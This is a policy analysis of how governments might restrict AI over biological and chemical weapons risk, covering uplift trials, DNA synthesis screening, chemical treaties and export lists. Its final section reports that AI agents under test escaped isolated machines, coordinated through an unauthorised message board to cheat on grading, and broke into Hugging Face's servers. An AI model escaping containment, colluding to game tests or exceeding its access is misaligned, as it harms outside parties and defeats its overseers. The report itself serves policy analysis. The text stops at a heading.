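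In a podcast from the research organisation RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says a model could help someone acquire a biological weapon, get past controls on materials, or design a biological agent that does not exist in nature. Language models mainly raise the chance that more people could make a known agent, while design tools raise the chance of a new one. This distinction may not last, because an AI agent built on a language model could operate a design tool for a user who does not understand it.

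Biological design tools are much harder to restrict than frontier language models. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier language model, and most of them host it themselves. The Hindustan Times points out that a fairly small model trained on good genomic data can design toxins or new viruses that infect bacteria. A university group can train one, and such groups often publish the parameters so that other scientists can check and extend the work. A letter like Lutnick's would achieve very little once people have downloaded the model.

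Existing AI rules mostly miss these tools as well. Many take far less computing power to train than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the American benchmark measures only cyber skill, and US export rules generally do not cover technology that is already published. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes stricter approval for riskier biological design work, with independent review and audit logs. That could work inside a university or company, but it would not bind someone running a downloaded copy at home.

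Developers can also leave dangerous data out of the training set. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for their openly published family of genome models. This makes the models less useful for designing such viruses, although a skilled person who had the missing data could train them on it.

### The AI-designed viruses

In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, said generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome for the first time. The researchers used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*.

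A design tool can now propose a whole working viral genome, not just a single protein. But these viruses were bacteriophages, which have very small genomes and do not infect people. Experts chose, built and tested the designs, and could find out quickly and safely which ones worked. Someone designing a virus to spread among people would have no comparable way to test whether it did. The result is weak evidence that even experts could design a pandemic virus with today's tools, and no evidence that a beginner could.

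It also has a medical use, since bacteriophages can kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* mentions a Californian laboratory that claims to have already given a patient a virus made with AI for this purpose.

### What beginners can do with a language model

Uplift means how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with other available means. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of uplift in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google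 and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. The difference of one person does not suggest that models hurt performance, and the trial was too small to rule out that they help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

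The intermediate results slightly favour the models. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence the estimate is 1.32, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 9%.

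Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the harder tasks.

A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial removed. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But a real attacker might be a trained biologist, or have more practice with AI than the participants, most of whom were undergraduates with four hours of training in its use.

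Beginners gain much more from models when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported 4.16-fold improvement is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy. On a virology troubleshooting test, beginners with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for beginners without them and 22.2% for experts.

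The comparison with experts may overstate how well the beginners did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models made no clear difference on one long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they removed most of the advantage of using a model by giving every participant the key scientific paper for that problem. If so, the models helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source.

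In the study, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because the participants were answering test questions, and the study did not measure what happens when someone plainly asks for help with a weapon.

Both studies used models from about the same period, so the models' age cannot explain why one found a large benefit and the other a small one. A more likely explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing problems that a beginner may not be able to describe to a model. That supports controlling the physical steps. But the best laboratory evidence is now more than a year behind the models on sale. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

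### How developers rate the danger

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between help with known weapons and help with new ones.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: help for an expert in creating a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can do the whole job without people |
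| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: significant help in making new ones |

OpenAI first applied its High rating in this area in July 2025, to its ChatGPT agent, as a precaution and without proof that a beginner could use the product to cause severe harm. Such proof is hard to get. The trial by Hong and colleagues involved 153 people over eight weeks and still left the answer uncertain. In its system card for the June 2026 models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but acknowledged that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both companies rate their own products, and an official with the same evidence might rate a model higher.

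The ratings already affect what biologists can do. Fable 5's filters at first blocked many ordinary biology questions. In August Anthropic cut these false blocks by about 85%, and in September it began giving vetted life scientists wider access. It also said it had repeatedly shut down attempts at misuse, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. This suggests some demand for such help, but it does not show how capable the people seeking it were.

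OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, the life-sciences model it introduced in April 2026. Its Rosalind Biodefense programme sponsors vetted developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness, and extends access to government partners. Scientists without access lose a valuable research tool. In October OpenAI described a project in which about 2,000 agents running on the model analysed data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

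No government is known to have ordered any of these limits, so they do not count as intervention. But they make intervention easier, because officials can ask a company to tighten a system it already runs.

### How suppliers check orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to a sequence they specify. In 2002 scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically, which meant that a person might not need a sample of a virus to make it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace today's checks on DNA orders to that experiment. Companies began to use screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

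A supplier that follows the guidance checks both the order and the buyer. Its software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before the company makes anything, and they may then fill, delay or refuse the order. Many worrying matches come from legitimate buyers, such as vaccine developers who need parts of dangerous viruses, so screening depends heavily on how well the supplier can judge the customer.

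Customer screening has always been weaker than sequence screening. Edward You, a former FBI agent who helped write the 2010 guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that its drafters knew a good deal about which sequences to worry about but did much less about customers' intentions. He would now bring in people who understand logistics and relations between customers and vendors.

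A supplier can also decline to screen. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls screening largely an honour system in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale, which a less careful rival may then win. Suppliers work in many countries, so a buyer refused in America might try elsewhere. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

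Design tools create a different problem for screening software because they can propose a sequence that keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the database. An American standard was due to change in October 2026 to require suppliers to catch dangerous sequences by function, not just by resemblance. Eleven days before the deadline, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the promised guidance. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is a hard scientific problem, and better AI may help both suppliers and people trying to evade screening.

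### The November policy

In April 2024 the Biden administration made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the requirements for certification. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight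 years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

Researchers who break these rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police purchases themselves.

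Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from any supplier, including those that do not screen customers. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy helps against them only if suppliers screen all their customers because some have federal money. Large suppliers may well do so, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to, and an attacker would look for a supplier of that kind.

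王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what three American experts told the journal *Science* about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford sees the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but worries that a buyer could spread small orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many benchtop machines are already in laboratories and that biologists can alter DNA without ordering any. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

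The November policy does not count as a similar intervention under the test used for the June order, because it changes who may buy DNA but does not change access to any model. It still addresses a danger that models are making worse, and it works regardless of which model a buyer has used.

A policy dated 20 July 2026 also works through federal funding. It bars funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with potentially serious consequences for society. It also restricts work with some foreign partners. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the government now judges research by what it might produce instead of using a list of named pathogens, so institutions must review all their life-sciences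 research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) connects the policy with the administration's wider concern about AI in biology.

### A mandate that almost everyone wants

Only Congress can readily extend screening to private buyers nationwide. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, technology leaders and scientists published a letter asking it to do so. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the signatories. FAI, a co-organiser, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed.

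The AI executives were asking for a rule whose costs would fall mainly on DNA makers, which is a reason to discount their claim that screening is among the "least disruptive" measures available. But the DNA makers agree with them. Careful suppliers want the rule partly because it would also apply to the competitors who undercut them.

Two bills in Congress address synthetic DNA screening. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, joined by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and NIST would set up a place to test new biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover all suppliers selling to US customers and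 subject them to audits and adversarial tests. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

NTI hopes the sponsors will merge the two bills and get the result passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse then and have to be reintroduced. California is considering its own bill, AB 1864, which Gammack welcomes even though he fears a patchwork of state laws.

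Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if the US mandates screening, foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep access to the US market, even without a treaty. This would probably work only for suppliers that export to the US. Hopkins also lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Despite broad agreement, Congress has not passed a law, perhaps because few voters have heard of the problem.

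### The rules that followed the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. US law then required laboratories to register if they transferred certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but those that only kept them usually did not have to tell anyone.

Within weeks, Congress passed the Patriot Act of October 2001, which barred several groups of people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing the listed agents. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories that held the agents to register with the government and people who needed access to pass a Justice Department security check. Officials already had a list of agents and a small regulatory programme, which legislators could expand. Screening for DNA orders is now at a similar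 stage, with software, trained staff and a draft law in place, but legislators have not yet had an urgent reason to act.

The new laws controlled materials and the people who handled them, and did not try to remove knowledge about anthrax from libraries or journals. A government alarmed by a biological attack today would have the same reasons to start with materials, but it could also limit a hosted model in a way it could never limit a textbook.

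The precedent gives reason to doubt that such controls fit the danger. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax. He died before any trial, and the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a check for criminal records or foreign allegiance would probably not have stopped him. Screening DNA customers has the same weakness, because a trusted scientist at a respected institute is unlikely to raise concern.

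In a 2010 study of the two laws, Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost per published paper on the agents they examined had risen two- to fivefold. The laws probably caused only part of that increase, because funding also grew very quickly in those years, which could by itself have reduced the number of papers per dollar.

### Britain's laboratory

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. *Great Britain*, a St. Kitts Nevis Observer article that reprints the official text, describes it as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed up to £100 million more, mostly as computing power and credits for using their models. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

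The laboratory will not license models or approve DNA orders, so it is not itself an intervention, but it may change what ministers do later. A government with its own experts in AI and biology can judge both a company's claim that a model is safe and more alarming claims. However, a laboratory that depends on two developers for most of its resources has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which would matter if its findings ever supported restricting one of their models.

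### Models, DNA or both

Rules on synthetic DNA have several advantages for a government. They apply whether a buyer used Claude, an openly published design tool or no AI at all. Like controls on chemical precursors, they affect a fairly small number of suppliers and customers. Most of the industry supports them, and no known restriction on an AI model has had as much agreement.

Controls on synthetic DNA also have too many gaps to rely on alone, for the reasons that Esvelt and Gronvall give. RAND proposes nine layers of defence because an attacker may get past any one of them. Limits on models add a useful layer earlier, when someone is still learning what to do. If design tools improve at disguising dangerous sequences faster than suppliers improve at recognising them, the case for controlling access to the tools will become stronger, but more copies of them will also be in circulation.

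For hosted language models, officials would most likely ask the developer to limit the strongest biological functions to vetted users. These functions are easier to separate from ordinary use than software repair is, because millions of people ask models to fix code but few need detailed help with viruses. Officials could therefore restrict that help without withdrawing the whole model. A test result would most likely prompt the request. CAISI already evaluates models for biological risks, and it might find that a model had crossed a threshold such as CB-2, or that a published jailbreak disabled a model's biology filters.

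Researchers would lose different things under the two approaches. Screening takes some of their time and adds paperwork, and Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030, alongside screening by more than 80% of suppliers. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues.

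Limits on models would hinder some researchers more. A filter that cannot distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker blocks both, as Fable 5's did at first. Vetting users helps, but as in cybersecurity, it favours large institutions over small clinics, start-ups and scientists in poor countries, even though these groups may benefit most from expert advice. Restricting openly published design tools would hinder research further, because scientists could no longer freely check or improve one another's models.

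### The five questions for biosecurity

For the worst case, RAND's researchers planned for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. The 1918 influenza, a natural pandemic, came close to that scale, killing an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Nobody can give a reliable probability for a deliberate pandemic, with or without AI. But when the possible harm is this large, a government can reasonably worry about even a modest increase in the number of people able to cause it.

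AI has not been decisive in any publicly known attack. The bacteriophages and the virology tests show growing capability, but they have not alarmed officials as Amazon's finding about Fable 5 did. Nobody can safely demonstrate an epidemic, but a tester could show that suppliers had failed to notice a suspicious order, and NIST's planned tests of suppliers may produce such evidence.

Governments have good points of control over DNA synthesis and hosted language models, but benchtop DNA synthesizers already in use and published design tools are much harder to control.

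The US government can set conditions on research funding and could send a developer another export letter, though that letter would raise the same legal doubts as before. It does not yet have a general power to make every DNA supplier screen every buyer. The European Commission has clearer authority over models, and that authority already covers biological risks.

Legitimate users would lose little from DNA screening, considerably more from crude biology filters, and the most from the recall of a general-purpose model, which the great majority of them never use for biology.

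Stricter control of DNA orders is therefore the most likely development, and there is a good chance that a US mandate will cover private buyers within a few years, even without a disaster. Quiet limits on the biological functions of hosted models are also likely. A full recall like the one in June would probably require an attack or a very alarming test result. After an attack, Congress would probably act as fast as it did in 2001.

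## Chemical engineering and chemical weapons

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so an attacker who wants to harm many people has to make a lot of the chemical. Raw materials, equipment and manufacturing skill therefore matter even more than they do in biology, and governments have controlled the materials and equipment for decades. Yet laws and company policies on dangerous AI usually name chemical weapons alongside biological ones, so limits on models could extend to chemistry even if officials know little about the danger there.

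### Three uses of AI in chemistry

Chemists use AI to design molecules, to work out how to make them, and to run the equipment that makes them.

| Use | What the AI does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules | Proposes compounds with chosen properties | Weapons: a new poison that is on no control list |
| Planning and scaling up production | Suggests starting materials, reaction steps and conditions | Weapons: an attacker needs less expertise |
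| Running a plant | Adjusts temperatures, pressures and flows | Industrial safety: fire, explosion or a toxic leak |
| Running an automated laboratory | Carries out experiments and may choose the next one | Both |

### The 2022 demonstration

Most of the worry about design goes back to one experiment. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, who worked at a small American drug-discovery company, and his colleagues reported that they had reversed the purpose of one of their tools. The tool generated molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those with high predicted toxicity. The researchers made it give those molecules higher scores instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 toxic candidates. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer research, reports that these included known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

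Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The scoring model's predictions are least reliable for compounds unlike those it was trained on, so the claim that some of the molecules would be worse than existing agents is weak. The experiment does show that redirecting a medical tool took little work.

Many similar tools are now available. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by expert advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), notes that some vendors barely check who their users are, and that anyone can install and run the open-source tools locally. No government is known to have restricted a drug-design tool because of the 2022 result. Officials acted quickly on Amazon's demonstration in June 2026, but they had to write to only one company.

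### From a proposed molecule to a weapon

A proposed molecule is only a design with predicted properties. It may be impossible to make, break down soon after it is made, or be less poisonous than predicted. An attacker would then have to produce it in quantity without being killed by it, store it, and deliver a harmful dose to the victims. OPCW's advisers say that past attempts have been hindered by the need for hands-on skill in troubleshooting and scaling up, and by the difficulty of getting equipment and precursors (the starting chemicals for an agent).

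The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production building. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, but the group never managed to make sarin on the far larger scale it had hoped for. A tool that designs new molecules would have helped Aum little, because sarin had been known since the 1930s, but a patient expert who could explain why production kept going wrong might have helped a good deal. Help with production is therefore more worrying than help with design, and it is also closer to what general language models do.

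Automated laboratories could eventually replace some of the hands-on skill. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions over the internet, and the provider's robots carry them out. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses each experiment based on earlier results. The OPCW's advisers warn that a user of such services could in principle obtain a complex molecule without handling precursors, so officials who monitor purchases would see only part of the activity. But the provider must still accept the job and supply the materials, which makes it a control point much like a DNA supplier. There are few providers to supervise, with the advisers citing a RAND count of 15 cloud-laboratory organisations. Research robots usually handle small amounts, so large-scale production would remain difficult.

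### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 measured

In December 2025 UK AISI reported that the best models beat its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Both figures combine the two sciences. The law firm CMS, summarising the findings, describes models as ahead of the experts in biology but only "fast catching up in chemistry", whereas UK AISI's own list of milestones puts models ahead in both. If CMS is right, the combined figures overstate the models' ability in chemistry.

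Developers rely heavily on one test, the chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 408 multiple-choice questions, compared with 1,273 in the biological part. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) places Amazon's model within the typical range for frontier models on such tests. Amazon's evaluators also used expert-written questions about pictures of chemical structures, to check that the model answered the safe ones and refused the dangerous ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the same 408 questions and added 675 on toxicity and chemical safety.

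The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, is the clearest example of evaluators putting more effort into assessing biological weapons risk than chemical weapons risk. Beam's evaluators assessed biological risk by testing the model's knowledge, its performance as an agent, its refusals and how much it helped human participants, but they assessed chemical risk only with a quiz. They acknowledge that a high score does not show that a model can help anyone make or use a chemical weapon. The questions are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

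Older work adds little. *EAIRA* (2025) proposed a chemical-risk benchmark for organisations such as the US Department of Energy, but its preliminary results cover only GPT-4o and o1, which both scored a moderate 0.6 on synthesis tasks. Nobody appears to have published a chemical counterpart to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners attempted steps in making a virus. Such a trial could use a harmless compound about as hard to make, so the lack of one probably reflects priorities. The workshops behind *Converging Risks*, which drew more than 300 people, according to FAS covered biosecurity, cyber, nuclear and military risks but had no separate strand on chemistry.

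The public evidence is too limited to show how much a current model would help a would-be chemical attacker. It is good evidence that models know a lot of chemistry, but an attacker could also find a lot of chemistry in a university library.

### The treaty and the export lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals that were unknown when governments wrote it. Monitoring is narrower than the ban and relies on three lists, called schedules, that rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. Plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations on site.

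A newly designed agent would therefore be illegal as a weapon but would not have to appear in any declaration. The OPCW's advisers write that thousands of chemical relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside present controls. AI planning tools might also find ways to make known agents from unlisted materials. Governments can amend the schedules, and they added the Novichok nerve agents in November 2019, some twenty months after Russian operatives used one in Salisbury. That amendment dealt with chemicals, and it took that long even after a shocking attack and with nearly everyone already knowing which chemicals to add.

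Export controls cover precursors and manufacturing equipment. About forty governments coordinate their lists through the Australia Group, which was formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. BIS, the bureau whose powers Lutnick used against Anthropic, enforces these lists in the United States. A BIS official worried about AI-assisted nerve agents could either stretch export law to cover remote use of a model, as Lutnick did, or tighten the lists, which exporters have followed for decades. Tightening the lists would be much easier to defend in court.

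### The American security programme that lapsed

Much of the danger comes from chemicals already stored in tanks. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme, which required the riskiest sites to meet 18 security standards. It covered about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the government checked workers and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist.

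The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). A later amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, proposed $70 million to administer the programme, but it has not been revived. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, describes the programme as discontinued and says site owners now decide for themselves what security they need.

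Chemical companies and officials told GAO's auditors that the watchlist checks were the part of the programme they missed most. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, roughly one in 38,000. Nobody has said whether any of the 13 meant harm. But the checks cost only about $500,000 a year, and companies cannot run them themselves because they have no access to the watchlist. GAO recommended that the government offer voluntary checks, but the department did not agree. The number of staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

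This history weakens the prediction that worried officials will tighten control of materials. The programme has been gone for more than three years, even though the industry wanted it and the House supported it almost unanimously. Politicians in Washington evidently feel little urgency about chemical security when there has been no recent attack.

### What the treaty organisation has done about AI

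The OPCW set up a working group of 15 experts, who met during 2025 and made 16 recommendations in March 2026. They want the organisation to monitor automated laboratories, keep a list of companies that sell AI synthesis tools, and help national authorities recognise signs of misuse, such as odd query patterns. For vendors, they discuss identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. They also want to use AI to find unlisted chemicals and production routes that inspectors should know about.

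None of this binds AI developers. The OPCW's advisers state that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and much of their report is about helping its staff process declarations and train inspectors. The organisation is also short of money. In *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), the Russian state news agency TASS quotes the director-general as saying that members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, and that all divisions would pause operational work while they reviewed their plans for 2027.

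Britain wants OPCW members to update verification for new technology, including at the treaty's 2028 review conference, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. That timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development, but a change to the treaty's inspection practice could outlast any particular AI model.

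### Will models come under control anyway?

There are good reasons to expect intervention over chemistry to come late, because there is little evidence about models and governments can already act on materials. States also look like a bigger chemical threat than amateurs. Britain's November statement to the treaty's members, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, mentions that AI could change the threat but calls Russia the gravest danger to the convention. A state with its own weapons chemists has little need for Claude, and an American licence rule would not stop it.

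The EU's code of practice and the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds already cover chemical as well as biological weapons. Amazon uses one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the September accord also mentions chemical threats. If a model crosses a shared threshold because of its biology test results, the developer may tighten its chemistry filters at the same time. Officials negotiating over a model would probably ask for both biological and chemical safeguards, since they would not want to have to justify leaving out nerve agents later.

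The two arguments are compatible. A government is unlikely to restrict a model over chemistry alone on present evidence, but a restriction that begins with biology could easily include chemistry. Chemists would then lose access because of evidence about biology. A chemical attack with clear help from a model would make a restriction over chemistry alone more likely, as would a convincing trial showing that a model lets beginners make something much more difficult than they could without it.

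### AI in hazardous plants

A more ordinary risk is that AI controlling a chemical plant could cause an accident. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a plant for 35 days. The system was a specialised controller, not a frontier model, but a bad decision by such a system could still cause a fire or a leak.

Governments learned to regulate these dangers through accidents. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. Congress ordered new safety rules in 1990, and the US labour department issued one in 1992. Companies handling dangerous quantities of certain chemicals must now analyse what could go wrong and review any significant change to technology or procedures before making it. Giving an AI system control of a process would seem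 to be such a change. Under the EU's AI Act, AI can be classed as high-risk when it is a safety component in regulated products such as pressure equipment.

Regulators could build on these rules by requiring tests under abnormal conditions, a human operator who can take over, and an emergency shutdown system that the AI cannot alter. Such requirements would be useful, but unlike the June order, they would govern a task. Officials might restrict the model itself if they feared it could help hackers take over a plant's controls, but the reason would be its cyber capability.

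### The five questions for chemistry

The worst case is severe, but probably less so than a pandemic. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals, and homeland security officials told GAO that the effects of an attack could range from deaths at the site to the equivalent of a nuclear explosion. That upper estimate is for chemicals already in storage, so an attacker would not need an AI model to invent anything.

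AI has played no decisive part in any publicly known chemical attack. The 2022 experiment was a visible warning, but it led mainly to discussion among specialists.

Governments have better control points in chemistry than in cybersecurity or biology. Precursors, production equipment and large plants are physical, so officials can count them, and cloud laboratories can check their customers. Governments cannot control design tools that people have already downloaded.

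Governments have strong legal powers over listed chemicals and exports. Their powers over AI models are the same as in biology. The US government's powers over chemical site security are weaker than in 2023.

Broad limits on AI help with chemistry would burden many people, because chemicals go into 96% of American manufactured goods, and students, farmers and cleaners have innocent questions about toxic ones. A filter aimed at warfare agents would affect them little. The most likely intervention is therefore a narrow restriction on hosted models, introduced alongside one on biology. New rules for AI in chemical plants will probably follow an accident.

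## Autonomous systems: software agents and self-driving machines

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a person approving each step. A spelling checker that suggests corrections has almost no autonomy, while a driverless taxi or a controller that runs a chemical plant overnight has a great deal.

Software agents and physical machines raise different problems for governments. An agent can reach any computer on the internet, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it at once. A self-driving car, drone or robot can hurt only people nearby, and it usually runs on narrower software than a frontier model. Governments have also regulated dangerous vehicles for a century, and many require a permit before a car may drive itself on public roads. No comparable permit exists for agents. (Autonomous weapons fall under military rules.)

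### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts open-source AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, on machines it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models escaped those machines, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No person directed the attack. Many agents already had the right answers to the test but wrongly expected the grading software to reject them, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

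Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

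Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on 20 July the company connected its agents to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI made the connection when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

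OpenAI could have known earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. The outside investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, could not judge how well its safeguards or response had worked, because their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

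The AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress within days. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House worked with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, while legislators complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The government issued no public order against GPT-5.6 Sol. In June officials had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 because of what it might do, yet they left it on sale after it was involved in a real attack. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had weakened the model's refusals for the test, so the incident did not show that the version on sale was unsafe.

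### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

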